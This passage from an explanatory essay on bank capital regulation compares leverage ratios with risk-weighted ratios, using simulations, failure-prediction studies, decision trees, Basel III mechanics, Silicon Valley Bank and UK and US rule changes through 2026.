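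The draft's simulations support the same conclusion. Optimisation should outperform equal weighting when the history is long, there are few assets, and the best portfolio is much better than an equally weighted one.

### A simulation of bank capital

A capital rule that charges the same for every loan resembles equal weighting. To find out when such a rule works, Aikman and colleagues simulated a bank with a large portfolio of corporate loans and compared three ways of setting its capital:

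1. Basel I requires £8 for every £100 lent.
2. The standardised approach of Basel II requires between £1.60 and £12, depending on the borrower's credit rating.
3. The internal ratings-based approach of Basel II relies on the bank's own estimates of default probabilities.

In the main test, the bank's estimate was the average default rate over the previous five years, the shortest period that the Basel Committee allowed. The researchers left out the formula's minimum default probability of 0.03% to see how the model performed without it.

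The default rates came from the rating agency Moody's yearly figures for corporate bonds from 1920 to 2011. Long quiet periods alternated with bursts of defaults. The researchers cut the record into overlapping ten-year blocks and joined randomly chosen blocks into 100 artificial histories of 100,000 years each. Using blocks kept bad years together as they had occurred. The mix of ratings in the portfolio matched the 2012 reports of four large British banks.

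The main measure was how often a year's losses exceeded the bank's capital. The Basel formula's target is 0.1%.

| Share of years in which losses exceeded capital | Basel I | Standardised approach | Internal ratings, 5 years of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole portfolio | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Loans rated B | 1.2% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Loans rated CCC to C | 30% | 18.7% | 6.4% |

For the whole portfolio, the internal ratings failed ten times as often as the formula was designed to allow. They also required only about two-thirds as much capital on average, so part of the difference comes from the amount of capital rather than how well the rule distributed it over time. When the researchers scaled down the standardised charges until both methods required the same average capital, the standardised approach still did better. For B-rated loans, Basel I had fewer failures than internal ratings while requiring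 about two-thirds as much capital.

The five-year average responded too late. After a few calm years, the last burst of defaults dropped out of the calculation, so the estimated risk and the capital requirement both fell. When defaults returned, the bank had too little capital, and the requirement rose sharply only after the losses had happened. A fixed charge avoids this cycle because it doesn't change with recent experience.

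Fat tails, where extreme outcomes are much more common than under a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, make the problem worse. Aikman and colleagues tested this with an artificial series of defaults, making its tails fatter while keeping its average and variance the same. The internal-ratings approach generally did worse as the tails got fatter. With fat tails, most short samples contain no disaster, so the loans look safe, but the few samples that include one make the loans look very risky.

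The lowest-rated loans gave the opposite result. They defaulted so often that even five years of data were informative, and a charge of £8 was far too low for them. The internal-ratings approach reduced failures by requiring two to three times as much capital as the other methods. For these loans, the bias of the simple rules was larger than the variance of the estimates.

More data also helped the model. When the internal ratings averaged about 20 years of defaults, they reached their target of 0.1% for a typical portfolio. The simulation may exaggerate this benefit because every artificial history reshuffles the same 92 years. Lending therefore never changes permanently, so old data never become misleading and fixed charges never go out of date. The researchers warn that using many years of data could be unhelpful if the economy changes. The simulated banks also never choose their estimates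 to reduce their capital requirement, which makes internal ratings look better than they might in practice.

### Ranking the warning signs of 2006

The second part of the study returned to real banks, using a larger version of Haldane and Madouros's sample. It covered 116 banks from 25 countries, 42 of which failed by the end of 2009. Aikman and colleagues compared 11 indicators from the end of 2006. For each, they found the cut-off that minimised half the false alarm rate minus half the hit rate. A perfect indicator would score −0.5, and a useless one would score 0.

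| Indicator | Warning sign | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage ratio | below 4.15% | −0.20 |
| Market value of shares ÷ total assets | below 10.14% | −0.20 |
| Wholesale funding (mostly borrowing from financial institutions and markets) | above $177 billion | −0.20 |
| Retail loans ÷ retail deposits | above 1.42 | −0.17 |
| Market value of shares ÷ risk-weighted assets | below 16.82% | −0.15 |
| Wholesale funding ÷ total assets | above 0.34 | −0.11 |
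| Risk-weighted capital ratio | below 8.72% | −0.11 |
| Growth of total assets in 2006 | above 11.2% | −0.10 |
| Net stable funding ratio | below 1.02 | −0.07 |
| Core funding ratio | below 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Liquid assets ÷ total assets | below 0.04 | −0.07 |

The leverage ratio again did much better than the risk-weighted ratio. The best cut-off for the risk-weighted ratio was 8.72%, above the median for surviving banks (8.34%), so it gave false alarms for more than half of them. Among funding measures, the loan-to-deposit ratio did better than the net stable funding ratio, a Basel III measure that applies different weights to many kinds of assets and debts.

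Simplicity alone did not make an indicator good, however. The share of liquid assets is as simple as the leverage ratio and came joint last. Wholesale funding in dollars did well, perhaps partly because it measures size, and a government is more likely to rescue a very large bank. The leverage ratio was also less useful for the American banks in the sample, which had already faced a minimum leverage ratio. None of these scores comes from an out-of-sample test, so all somewhat overstate how well the indicators predict.

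### A decision tree with four questions

Banks fail for different reasons, so a supervisor will usually want to combine several indicators. Economists normally do this with a regression, which adds up the indicators after giving each a weight. Aikman and colleagues instead proposed a fast-and-frugal tree, a short list of yes-or-no questions, each of which can settle the matter at once. The method was already known in medicine, where a similar tree helps doctors decide whether a patient with chest pain needs intensive care. It starts with one feature of the electrocardiogram and asks about symptoms only if that feature is normal.

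The researchers took the bank tree's cut-offs from their ranking and ordered the questions by economic judgement:

```
1. Is the leverage ratio below 4.1%?
   |-- yes: RED FLAG
   |-- no
       2. Is the market value of shares below 16.8% of
          risk-weighted assets?
          |-- yes: RED FLAG
          |-- no
              3. Is wholesale funding below $177 billion?
                 |-- yes: GREEN FLAG
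                 |-- no
                     4. Are loans more than 1.4 times deposits?
                        |-- yes: RED FLAG
                        |-- no: GREEN FLAG
```

A bank with too little capital gets a red flag regardless of its other figures. To get a green flag, a bank needs enough capital and either little wholesale funding or enough deposits to support its loans, because a well-capitalised bank can still fail in a run. The tree's second question uses risk-weighted assets to catch banks whose assets are unusually risky, so the tree is not purely a leverage rule.

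The Swiss bank UBS, which needed a government rescue in the crisis, had a leverage ratio of 1.7% at the end of 2006, so it gets a red flag at the first question. Its second ratio was well above 16.8% and its loans were well below 1.4 times its deposits. A regression would have weighed these reassuring figures against the low leverage ratio and might have given a weaker warning.

The American bank Wachovia shows the opposite weakness, because it gets a green flag even though it failed. It passes the first two questions, with a leverage ratio of 5.6% and shares worth 20.4% of its risk-weighted assets. Its wholesale funding was too high for a green flag at the third question, but it gets one at the fourth because its loans were only 1.21 times its deposits. Wachovia failed partly because of its large holdings of subprime mortgages, which none of the four questions covers.

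Across the whole sample, the four-question tree missed 18% of the failures and gave false alarms for 50% of the survivors. Without the question about wholesale funding, it missed 13% and gave false alarms for 63%. The leverage ratio alone missed 26% and gave false alarms for 35%, which is better than either tree if both kinds of error count equally. Applied to all 116 banks, these rates mean that the four-question tree caught about three more failures than the leverage ratio and wrongly flagged about eleven more survivors. The four-question tree is better than the leverage ratio only if the regulator gives the miss rate nearly twice the weight of the false alarm rate. A more cautious regulator could also rearrange the tree's questions to give a red flag to any bank with more than $177 billion of wholesale funding, which would reduce misses and raise false alarms.

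Aikman and colleagues compared trees with a logistic regression on the same indicators, in the out-of-sample test described earlier. A regression produces a probability of failure, so its misses and false alarms depend on the probability chosen to trigger a red flag. They therefore compared the two methods' hit rates at each false-alarm rate. They also built trees with a statistical procedure that used the data to choose the cut-offs, the order of the questions and the exits.

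Neither method was clearly better. With four indicators, the regression had a better combination of hits and false alarms than the statistically built tree, but not a better one than the tree based on judgement. When the researchers dropped wholesale funding and used the other three indicators, the statistically built tree tended to do better than the regression. They concluded only that a tree can perform comparably to a regression and is easier to explain.

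Two features of the test limit even that conclusion. The people who ordered the questions by judgement already knew how the crisis had unfolded, which may be why their tree did slightly better than the statistical ones. The regression was also a simple model, with only four or five numbers to estimate. The test therefore shows that a tree can match a small regression, but it does not show how either would compare with a model that used dozens of indicators.

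### When simple rules win

Some conditions favour a simple rule in all of these studies. The most obvious is a shortage of data, since a crisis with 42 failures provides too few cases to estimate many parameters. Fat tails make the shortage worse, because even a long record may contain only a few of the events that matter.

A simple rule also has an advantage when there are many highly correlated cues. Estimating a separate weight for each cue is then difficult, as the two nearly identical assets showed, and improves predictions little. If two cues usually lead to the same prediction, most sensible ways of weighting them produce similar results, so using equal weights or a single cue introduces little bias.

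The most important condition is that the relation between the cue and the outcome holds steady. Suppose that in the earlier loan example average losses rise permanently by four points, to 8% for class A and 10% for class B. Five years later, leaving noise aside, the expected squared errors are:

| Method | Error before the change | Error five years after |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prediction of 5% | 1.00 | 17.00 |
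| Average of the past 20 years | 0.45 | 9.45 |
| Average of the past 5 years | 1.80 | 1.80 |

The five-year average was the worst method before the change and is now by far the best. Neth and colleagues argue that change favours simple rules because old data lose their relevance, leaving too little useful data to fit a complicated model. They are right about the complicated model, and the 20-year average has the same problem with old data. But the change hurts a fixed number more, because a fixed number adjusts only when someone revises it.

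A cue can also remain useful after its cut-off stops working. If an accounting change raised every bank's leverage ratio by one percentage point, the ratio would still rank the banks in the same order, but a cut-off of 4.1% would miss many weak ones. A supervisor could instead flag the tenth of banks with the lowest ratios, though that rule would flag the same number of banks in good times as in bad. A compute threshold would also need revising if developers learned to build equally capable models with less computation.

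Regulation can itself change the relation, as it may have done when banks learned to manage their risk-weighted ratios.

### Whether a better model could use all the information

Regularisation is a compromise between a simple rule and a model whose estimates are used unadjusted. It pulls the model's estimates part of the way towards a plausible starting value. In the loan example, a regulator could predict the midpoint between 5% and each class's recent average. With five years of data, this has a squared bias of 0.25 and a variance of 0.45. The total of 0.70 is lower than both the simple rule's 1.00 and the model's 1.80. With 20 years, the midpoint's total is 0.36, again better than either. The best weight on the recent average with *n* years of data is *n* ÷ (*n* + 9), which is about 36% with five years and 69% with twenty. This weight is never zero, so ignoring the data completely is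 never best in this example.

In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018), Parpart, Jones and Love turned this idea into a general objection to the claim that less information can be better. They studied two simple rules for comparing a pair of options, such as judging which of two houses sold for more. Tallying counts how many cues favour each house, giving every cue the same weight. Take-the-best uses only the most reliable cue on which the houses differ.

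Parpart and her co-authors compared these rules with ridge regression, a common form of regularisation. It chooses the weights that minimise

squared prediction error + *θ* × sum of the squared weights.

If *θ* is zero, this is ordinary regression. A larger *θ* pulls all the weights towards zero, which is equivalent to a stronger prior belief that no cue matters much. The researchers assumed that the direction of each cue is known, for instance that more bedrooms never lower a price, and proved that as *θ* grows without limit, the weights shrink towards zero but become equal relative to each other. Only their relative size affects the choice between two houses, so the model makes the same choices as tallying in the limit. A related model, which gradually ignores the correlations between cues, becomes take-the-best. Both simple rules are therefore extreme cases of a regularised model, in which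 the prior belief is so strong that no amount of data can change it.

They tested the models on 20 datasets that earlier researchers had used to show the strength of simple rules. In all 20, a model between the extremes predicted best, whether it was trained on 10, 20 or 115 pairs. Comparing only the extremes produced the usual reversal. On house prices, for example, take-the-best beat ordinary regression with 20 training pairs and lost to it with 100. Regression did better than tallying when both methods were given the directions of the cues in advance, so some of the earlier success of simple rules had come from regression getting the directions wrong in small samples. A bank supervisor wouldn't make that mistake, since nobody doubts that more capital makes a bank safer.

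This is a strong objection to the idea that ignoring information is an advantage in itself. A simple rule can beat a badly fitted model, but a well-fitted model should do at least as well as either. In practice, fitting the model well is difficult. Parpart and colleagues guarantee the best result only if the prior belief is correct, and they drew their training and test pairs from the same dataset. A regulator has to choose the starting value and the strength of the pull before the next crisis, with data from a few past ones. In the loan example, with a starting value of 7% and 20 years of data, the midpoint would have an error of 1.36, three times the plain average's 0.45.

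The portfolio studies suggest that this difficulty is serious but sometimes manageable. DeMiguel and colleagues tested a well-known method that pulls estimated returns towards a common value. It had a lower Sharpe ratio than equal weighting in all but one of the datasets they reported. The pull was too weak to prevent extreme portfolios. Methods that combined such a pull with a ban on negative holdings did much better. Yuan and Zhou found that mixing equal weights with an optimised portfolio beats equal weights alone when the number of assets is small compared with the months of data.

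The remaining case for simplicity is therefore largely practical. A regulator who doesn't know how much to trust the data may prefer a rule whose errors are easy to understand and whose results outsiders can check. Neth and colleagues suggested that simple rules would also be harder for banks to evade, but admitted that this was speculation because regulators had not yet tried such rules. None of these reasons requires a regulator to discard the finer information.

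The bank simulation includes an example of combining a risk-sensitive model with a simple rule. When Aikman and colleagues stopped the estimated default probability from falling below half its historical average, the internal ratings produced no failures for loans rated from AA to B and generally required less capital than the standardised approach. The model could still distinguish between safer and riskier loans, and the floor prevented a few quiet years from reducing the requirement too far.

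## 2013 to 2026: Later bank evidence and the rules that combined both ratios

After 2012, several researchers retested the finding that the leverage ratio had predicted bank failures better than the risk-weighted ratio. By then regulators were already adding a leverage requirement to the international rules while keeping the risk weights. Large banks would have to meet both requirements, so how the two work together began to matter, as well as which ratio predicts better.

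### American banks from 1992 to 2012

Mayes and Stremmel (2014), in *The Effectiveness of Capital Adequacy Measures in Predicting Bank Distress*, used quarterly reports from 16,188 American banks from the end of 1992 to the middle of 2012. Of these, 553 failed or needed official assistance. The logit model combined a capital ratio with measures of bad loans, costs, earnings, liquidity, volatile funding and economic growth. They ran it separately with the leverage ratio, the risk-weighted ratio, and capital divided by gross revenue.

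The model flagged a bank if it estimated the probability of failure at above 50%. It caught 80.11% of the troubled banks with the leverage ratio and 79.93% with the risk-weighted ratio, a difference of one bank in a sample of 553, and gave no false alarms with either. With the revenue ratio it caught only 59%. The model ranked troubled banks against healthy ones slightly better with the risk-weighted ratio than with the leverage ratio (0.971 against 0.970), and it also fitted the data slightly better. Mayes and Stremmel conclude that the leverage ratio performs a little better, but in their figures for the whole sample the two ratios are tied.

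The tie may partly reflect how the study measured risk-weighted capital. Its risk-weighted ratio averaged 10.0% and its leverage ratio 9.4%, with a correlation of 0.93. Yet one of its charts shows risk-weighted assets between 50% and 80% of total assets, so the average risk-weighted ratio should have been well above the leverage ratio. The two variables were probably more alike than the ratios that regulators use.

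The warnings also came late. The 80% figure uses each troubled bank's last available report, when these banks' leverage ratios averaged −1.3%. With data from three or four quarters earlier, every version of the model predicted only about one failure in seven. For predictions two quarters ahead, the study's text gives a success rate of nearly 80%, but its table gives 15%.

Mayes and Stremmel had a more encouraging result for simple models in general. When they fitted the leverage version of their model to data up to mid-2007 and applied it to the banks' later reports, it identified 368 of 443 failures. The signs of a failing bank had evidently not changed much in the crisis. Mayes and Stremmel did not publish the same test for the risk-weighted ratio.

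They also ran the model separately for the banks under each federal supervisor. Their percentages correspond to these numbers of banks:

| Supervisor | Troubled banks | Caught with leverage ratio | Caught with risk-weighted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation | 315 | 270 | 274 |
| Federal Reserve | 56 | 50 | 46 |
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency | 116 | 83 | 86 |
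| Office of Thrift Supervision | 66 | 41 | 39 |

Mayes and Stremmel treat the Federal Reserve's banks as the more complex ones and conclude that the leverage ratio works best for complex banks. The leverage version did fit that group clearly better. But the difference in failures caught is only four banks, and the group consists of state-chartered commercial banks rather than the holding companies they have in mind. They describe the Comptroller's banks as larger, and among them the risk-weighted ratio caught more failures.

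### Large and small American banks

Yang (2016), in *Predicting bank failures*, tested the effect of size more directly. The sample was 7,686 American commercial banks, 417 of which failed between 2008 and 2012. Yang classed the largest tenth as large banks, measured capital a year before each outcome, and controlled for loan quality, earnings, funding, local house prices and the condition of any parent company.

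An extra percentage point on the leverage ratio reduced an average failed bank's estimated probability of failure by 1.4 points, and an extra point on the risk-weighted ratio reduced it by 1.1. Most of that gap exists because a point on the leverage ratio takes more capital. The average failed bank had a leverage ratio of 6.7% and a risk-weighted ratio of 8.5%, so the same amount of new capital would raise the risk-weighted ratio about 1.3 times as much as the leverage ratio.

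The gap was wider among large banks, at 3.1 points against 1.5, and different units are unlikely to explain all of it. Yang then checked whether each ratio improved a model that already contained the other. For large banks, adding the leverage ratio improved the fit by an amount that would occur by chance less than 0.2% of the time, while adding the risk-weighted ratio made almost no difference. For small banks, adding the leverage ratio did not improve the fit.

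Most of Yang's large banks are much smaller than those in Haldane and Madouros's 2012 study. Hardly any of the 100 largest American banks failed outright, and Yang did not count rescued banks as failures. The leverage ratio's advantage also depends on the test's setup. When Yang used average capital from late 2007 to the third quarter of 2008, the ordinary leverage ratio was significant for large banks only at the 10% level. A version that included off-balance-sheet exposures was significant at 5%, and the risk-weighted ratio was not significant at all.

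Yang's charts also support the older finding by Estrella and colleagues that risk weights help most over long periods. The failed banks had lower risk-weighted ratios than the survivors throughout the six years before they failed, but their leverage ratios were lower only in the last two and a half to three years.

Haldane and Madouros had suggested that the leverage ratio did poorly among small American banks either because the existing American leverage requirement had made it less informative or because small banks' risks were easier to measure. All the banks in Yang's study faced that requirement, and the leverage ratio still did better for the large ones, which favours the second explanation. Yang suggests that large banks have more complex assets and that some can use internal models to make their risk look lower. The study cites Mariathasan and Merrouche, who found that banks reported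 lower risk after they adopted internal ratings, especially if they were short of capital.

### Three requirements instead of one

Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021), in *The more the merrier?*, asked whether a regulator would do better with several simple requirements than with one. They used pre-crisis data on 76 banks worldwide, each with more than $100 billion in assets. Besides the two capital ratios, they tested the net stable funding ratio, which compares a bank's stable funding with its long-term assets.

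Their combined rule flags a bank if it falls below any one of three thresholds. Like the fast-and-frugal tree, it does not let a good figure on one measure make up for a bad figure on another. For each share of failures that a regulator might want to catch, the researchers looked for the thresholds that gave the fewest false alarms. In a blog post about the paper, Buckmann and colleagues give the thresholds needed to catch 85% of the failures:

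| Rule | Leverage ratio | Risk-weighted ratio | Net stable funding ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three together | 4.15% | 5.52% | 76% |
| Leverage ratio alone | 5.00% | – | – |
| Risk-weighted ratio alone | – | 9.04% | – |
| Net stable funding ratio alone | – | – | 109% |

With three measures, each threshold can be less strict. The risk-weighted threshold falls from 9.04% to 5.52%, so it flags only banks that are very weak on that measure. The combined rule also gave fewer false alarms than any single measure at this hit rate. But the leverage ratio alone did just as well if the regulator was content to catch less than 80% of the failures. The extra measures are therefore most useful to a regulator much more worried about missed failures than false alarms.

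A combined rule has a built-in advantage when its three thresholds are chosen and tested on the same 76 banks. Two of them can be set so low that they have no effect, so the best combination cannot do worse than the best single measure. A fair comparison needs banks that were not used to choose the thresholds. The researchers ran such tests and concluded that their results generally support a small set of requirements.

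The risk-weighted ratio was the worst of the three predictors and the only one that most banks had been required to meet. The researchers link this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less informative once people are judged by it. They therefore compared North America, where regulators had already set a minimum leverage ratio, with the rest of the world. The risk-weighted ratio was the better predictor of failure in North America, while the leverage ratio was better elsewhere.

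That supports the first of Haldane and Madouros's explanations, while Yang's results support the second. The two studies covered very different banks, and splitting 76 banks by region leaves few failures in each group. Buckmann and colleagues also point out that the kinds of risk may have differed between regions. Both explanations could be right, since a requirement can change what banks do and some banks' risks can also be harder to measure than others'.

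### How a leverage requirement can encourage risk

None of these studies shows what banks would do if the leverage ratio became the requirement that limited them. The main objection to such a change is that the leverage ratio requires the same capital per pound of every asset, which makes safe assets relatively expensive to hold. Suppose a bank earns £0.40 a year on £100 of mortgages and £1.20 on £100 of company loans, after funding costs and expected losses. Mortgages carry a risk weight of 20% and company loans 100%.

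| Requirement | Asset | Capital per £100 | Yearly return on that capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% of risk-weighted assets | Mortgages | £1.60 | 25% |
| 8% of risk-weighted assets | Company loans | £8.00 | 15% |
| 3% of all assets | Mortgages | £3.00 | 13% |
| 3% of all assets | Company loans | £3.00 | 40% |

The bank prefers mortgages under the risk-weighted requirement and company loans under the leverage requirement. Economists call such a move into riskier assets "risk-shifting".

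The bank also holds more capital than before, which makes it safer. A bank with £100 of mortgages needs £1.60 of capital under the risk-weighted requirement alone, so it fails if its mortgages lose more than 1.6% of their value. With the leverage requirement added, the bank needs £3 and can survive losses of up to 3%. But it can now replace nearly £22 of its mortgages with company loans without raising more capital. Beyond that point, the risk-weighted requirement exceeds £3, so moving into riskier assets again requires extra capital.

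Whether this bank ends up safer depends on how accurate the weights are. If company loans lose five times as much as mortgages in a crisis, as the weights imply, the bank still fails when mortgage losses pass 1.6%, because the shift into company loans cancels the benefit of the extra capital. If company loans lose only three times as much, the bank survives mortgage losses of up to 2.1%, and if they lose eight times as much, it fails at 1.2%. A bank that shifts less than the maximum keeps some of the benefit even when the weights are correct.

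The result would be much worse if the regulator had abolished the risk weights. The bank could then lend only to companies while holding £3 of capital, and a 3% loss on those loans would ruin it. At the five-to-one ratio, company loans lose 3% when mortgages lose only 0.6%.

The Bank of England working paper *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability*, whose abstract appears in Finadium's *BoE working paper*, studied this trade-off with a theoretical model and data on a large sample of EU banks. In the model, a leverage requirement gives the banks it binds a reason to take more risk, but the benefit of the extra capital should outweigh the added risk. The data supported both predictions. The paper studied a leverage requirement added to risk weights, so its result does not extend to a system that relies on the leverage ratio alone.

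A leverage requirement may also lead banks to report risk more truthfully in their internal models. Yang attributes this argument to the economist J. M. Blum, who started from the fact that a bank knows more about its own risks than its supervisor does. If a leverage requirement limits how far the bank's capital can fall, the bank gains less by understating its risks. On this view, the crude leverage requirement is useful partly because it improves the information used to set the risk-based requirement.

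Banks can also find ways around a simple rule. Ellis, Giannetti and Jotikasthira (2026), in *The Stringency and Complexity of Post Crisis Bank Regulation*, studied this using records of changes in bank regulation in 21 economies from 1995 to 2025. They used a large language model to compare pairs of changes and rate which was stricter and which was more complex. They then tracked a standard estimate of financial firms' capital shortfall in a crisis.

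After rule changes that were both strict and complex, this estimate fell by about 22% over two years. After strict but simple changes, it also fell, but the effect disappeared within a year. Ellis and colleagues think firms found it easier to avoid the simple rules. Complex changes that were not strict did harm, because bank shares then lagged well behind the rest of the market.

Neth and colleagues had speculated that simple rules would be harder to evade, and this is some of the most direct evidence against that idea. It is still weak evidence about leverage ratios, because the records include many kinds of rule. For example, one rule the study describes as strict but simple is a limit on mortgages relative to house prices. The simple and complex changes may therefore have differed in what they regulated as well as in complexity.

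### What Basel III combined

Basel III, which the Basel Committee agreed in stages from 2010, kept the risk weights and raised the amount of capital required. Tier 1 capital had to be at least 6% of risk-weighted assets, with a further buffer of 2.5%. The Committee also added two limits on how far risk estimates could reduce a bank's required capital. One is a minimum leverage ratio of 3%. The other is an output floor, which applies to banks that use internal models. Their risk-weighted assets must be at least 72.5% of what the standard weights would give.

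A bank must meet every requirement at once, so the one that demands the most capital is the one that binds. A backstop is a requirement that regulators expect to bind only occasionally, when another requirement has fallen too low. The figures for two imaginary banks, per £100 of exposures, are:

| | Low-risk bank | High-risk bank |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted assets from internal models | £25.00 | £60.00 |
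| Risk-weighted assets from standard weights | £40.00 | £90.00 |
| Output floor (72.5% of the standard figure) | £29.00 | £65.25 |
| Capital needed at 8.5% of the model figure | £2.13 | £5.10 |
| Capital needed at 8.5% of the output floor | £2.47 | £5.55 |
| Capital needed for a 3% leverage ratio | £3.00 | £3.00 |
| Binding requirement | Leverage ratio | Output floor |

If the low-risk bank changes its models so that its risk-weighted assets fall from £25 to £15, the leverage requirement means it still needs £3 of capital. The high-risk bank's models could understate its risk by about 40% before a 3% leverage ratio made any difference, so there the output floor is what guards against understatement. Haldane and Madouros had considered floors of this kind a weaker remedy than removing internal models, and the bank must now calculate the standard weights as well.

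The leverage ratio binds for a bank when its average risk weight is below the leverage requirement divided by the risk-weighted requirement. With requirements of 3% and 8.5%, that threshold is about 35%. If a country raises only its leverage requirement, the threshold rises and the leverage backstop binds for more banks. The United States did this in 2014, when it set a leverage requirement of 5% for its largest banking groups and 6% for their main banking subsidiaries. For a group with a risk-weighted requirement of 11%, a 5% leverage requirement binds when the average risk weight is below about 45%.

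Banks also move by themselves towards the point where both requirements bind equally. A bank bound by the risk-weighted requirement needs little extra capital to add low-weight assets, and one bound by the leverage requirement needs no more capital for high-weight assets than for low-weight ones. The Bank of England expects banks to adjust until they reach that point (*Financial Stability in Focus*, 2026). If they all did, every bank subject to the same requirements would have the same average risk weight, and the two ratios would rank the banks in the same order. A supervisor would then learn less from having both ratios.

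Some economists think that overlapping requirements also send business to the wrong banks. Ellis and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Greenwood, Hanson, Stein and Sunderam, who counted at least ten overlapping capital requirements on the largest American banks. When different requirements bind at different banks, a loan may go to the bank with room under its own limit instead of the one best able to judge the borrower. Greenwood and his co-authors still thought the largest banks should hold somewhat more capital.

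### Silicon Valley Bank

In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank, a California bank that served technology companies, failed in a way that neither ratio was designed to detect. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term government and mortgage bonds while interest rates were low. When rates rose, the bonds lost value. The bank announced that it had sold some of them at a loss, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and regulators closed it within two days.

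An imaginary bank with assets of 100 and capital of 8 shows why capital ratios can miss this. It holds 60 in loans with a risk weight of 100% and 40 in ten-year government bonds that pay 1.5% a year and have a risk weight of zero. Its leverage ratio is 8% and its risk-weighted ratio is 13.3%, both comfortable. If market interest rates for such bonds rise to 4.5%, the bonds lose about 24% of their value, or 9.5, which is more than the bank's capital.

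Both ratios may stay the same when rising interest rates reduce the market value of a bank's government bonds, because accounting rules let the bank keep the bonds at their original value if it intends to hold them until they are repaid. The zero risk weight correctly reflects the risk of default, since the government will repay the bonds in full. The leverage ratio requires the same capital for a ten-year bond as for a one-month bond, although the ten-year bond loses far more value when rates rise. The bank can wait for repayment as long as its depositors stay, but if they leave, it has to sell the bonds and take the loss.

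Regulators can address a risk of this kind with a separate requirement. In Britain, supervisors set additional capital requirements for each bank to cover risks that the standard weights miss. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) gives interest-rate risk as an example and says that Silicon Valley Bank's failure showed its importance. This approach depends on supervisors noticing the risk and acting on it. *When more financial regulation is not better*, an opinion article in Diplomatic Courier, cites the Federal Reserve's own report on the failure as evidence that supervisors sometimes do not know about a bank's risks, or cannot stop the bank when they do.

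The first major American proposal after the failure came on 27 July 2023, when Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, announced higher capital requirements for all banks with assets above $100 billion. BusinessTech asked in *The Era of Counter-Intuitive Prudential Regulation* why regulators were targeting the largest banks when smaller ones had failed. But Silicon Valley Bank had about $200 billion in assets, so the proposal would have covered a bank of its size.

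### The loosening of 2025 and 2026

Ellis and colleagues describe how American policy has since shifted towards lower capital requirements, with a lighter version of the remaining Basel III rules and a cut in the enhanced supplementary leverage ratio, the extra leverage requirement for the largest banks. According to the Bank of England, the cut took effect on 1 April 2026, and banks could adopt it early, from 1 January.

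One argument for such cuts is that leverage requirements can restrict bond trading. A bank that lends cash for a few days against government bonds takes little risk and earns a very small margin. The loan has a low risk weight but counts in full towards the leverage ratio. A bank close to its leverage limit may therefore do less of this lending, even in a crisis, when investors most need to turn bonds into cash. Ellis and colleagues report that leverage requirements made banks' dealing arms less able to trade corporate bonds. Mutual funds took over some of this trading, and part of the corporate bond market became more fragile when investors withdrew from those funds.

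In 2015 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee expected the risk-weighted requirement to be the binding one for most banks most of the time. By December 2025 the leverage requirement was binding for three of the seven major UK banks, mainly because average risk weights had fallen by 7½ percentage points since the start of 2016. On current balance sheets, that fall reduced the capital implied by the Committee's system-wide benchmark by about £60 billion. In December 2025 the Committee also cut the benchmark itself from 14% to 13% of risk-weighted assets.

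A fall in risk weights is harmless if banks have become safer, and the Bank of England found some evidence that they had. It also found growth in complex and opaque lending, including loans that support investment funds and other non-bank financial firms. Risk weights are least reliable for this kind of lending, so the Bank concluded that the leverage ratio was still important. The ratio was binding more often, but the Bank did not consider that a sufficient reason for a broad cut in the requirement.

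The changes it proposed in July 2026 instead targeted particular features of the British rules. Britain had linked part of the leverage requirement to the countercyclical buffer, extra capital that the Committee can require in good times and release in bad ones. In 2019 the Committee decided to raise the normal level of this buffer from 1% to 2%, and the bank supervisor reduced other risk-weighted requirements to compensate. Nobody made an offsetting cut to the leverage requirement, so it rose by accident.

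The effect of the package is easiest to see for an imaginary bank that lends only in Britain and has a systemic buffer (extra capital for banks whose failure would do wide damage) of 1% of risk-weighted assets:

| Part of the leverage requirement | Existing rules | July 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 3.25% | 3.00% |
| General buffer, which the Committee could release | – | 0.25% |
| Systemic buffer | 0.35% | 0.50% |
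| Countercyclical buffer | 0.70% | – |
| Total | 4.30% | 3.75% |

The fall for large British banks as a group would be only about 0.2 percentage points once the Bank includes the capital they need to pass its stress tests. Banks that lend mainly in Britain would generally gain most.

Large banks wanted such a change. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe, which represents them, complained that the British rules went beyond international standards and had become "increasingly binding" (Cyprus Mail, *Bank of England announces plan to relax bank capital requirements*, 2026). In September, Mok (2026) reported in *NatWest, HSBC leverage headrooms hit record lows* that two of the largest banks had less room above their leverage requirements than ever before.

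FStech's *Bank of England plans to ease bank capital requirements* also reported concerns within the Committee that the changes could increase risks in financial markets. The Committee still intended to consult on the package, but first wanted to study the effect on the market for British government bonds, in case the proposals needed adjusting. Alexander (2026), in *UK leverage ratio relief may not boost gilts intermediation*, reported that by December 2026 an industry panel doubted that leverage relief would help that market much and wanted other measures.

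In November 2026 the Committee also backed lower capital requirements for the largest domestically focused lenders, while keeping its 13% benchmark, according to Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026). The Bank of England estimates that its reforms as a whole could allow another £175 billion of lending, according to Business Quarter's *Bank proposes lower capital requirements for lenders* (2026).

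In January 2026 Britain also raised the deposit threshold at which banks must meet the leverage requirement from £50 billion to £75 billion, and supervisors now use a three-year average of deposits (Lewis 2025, *PRA confirms changes to retail deposits threshold*). A threshold fixed in pounds covers more banks every year as the economy grows, even if nobody has decided that it should. The supervisor plans to consult on adjusting such thresholds automatically.

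Other jurisdictions have taken different approaches. Ellis and colleagues report that the European Union is raising requirements for many large banks through the output floor and new risk weights, while also trying to simplify its rulebook. Switzerland has proposed requiring UBS to hold much more capital after its takeover of Credit Suisse. Australia, which said in 2012 that it did not plan to introduce a leverage ratio, now requires one of 3.5%. Britain will apply the last parts of Basel III from January 2027, and the output floor will reach full strength in 2030.

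Regulators therefore rely on the leverage ratio much more than they did in 2007, when most countries had no leverage requirement. Since 2025 the United States has reduced the ratio's role and Britain has proposed to do so, mainly because the requirement was binding more often than regulators had intended and made low-risk business expensive. The Bank of England still defends the ratio much as Haldane and Madouros did, as protection against risk weights that may be wrong when banking is complex and data are scarce. But it has not adopted their suggestion to give the leverage and risk-weighted ratios more equal standing.

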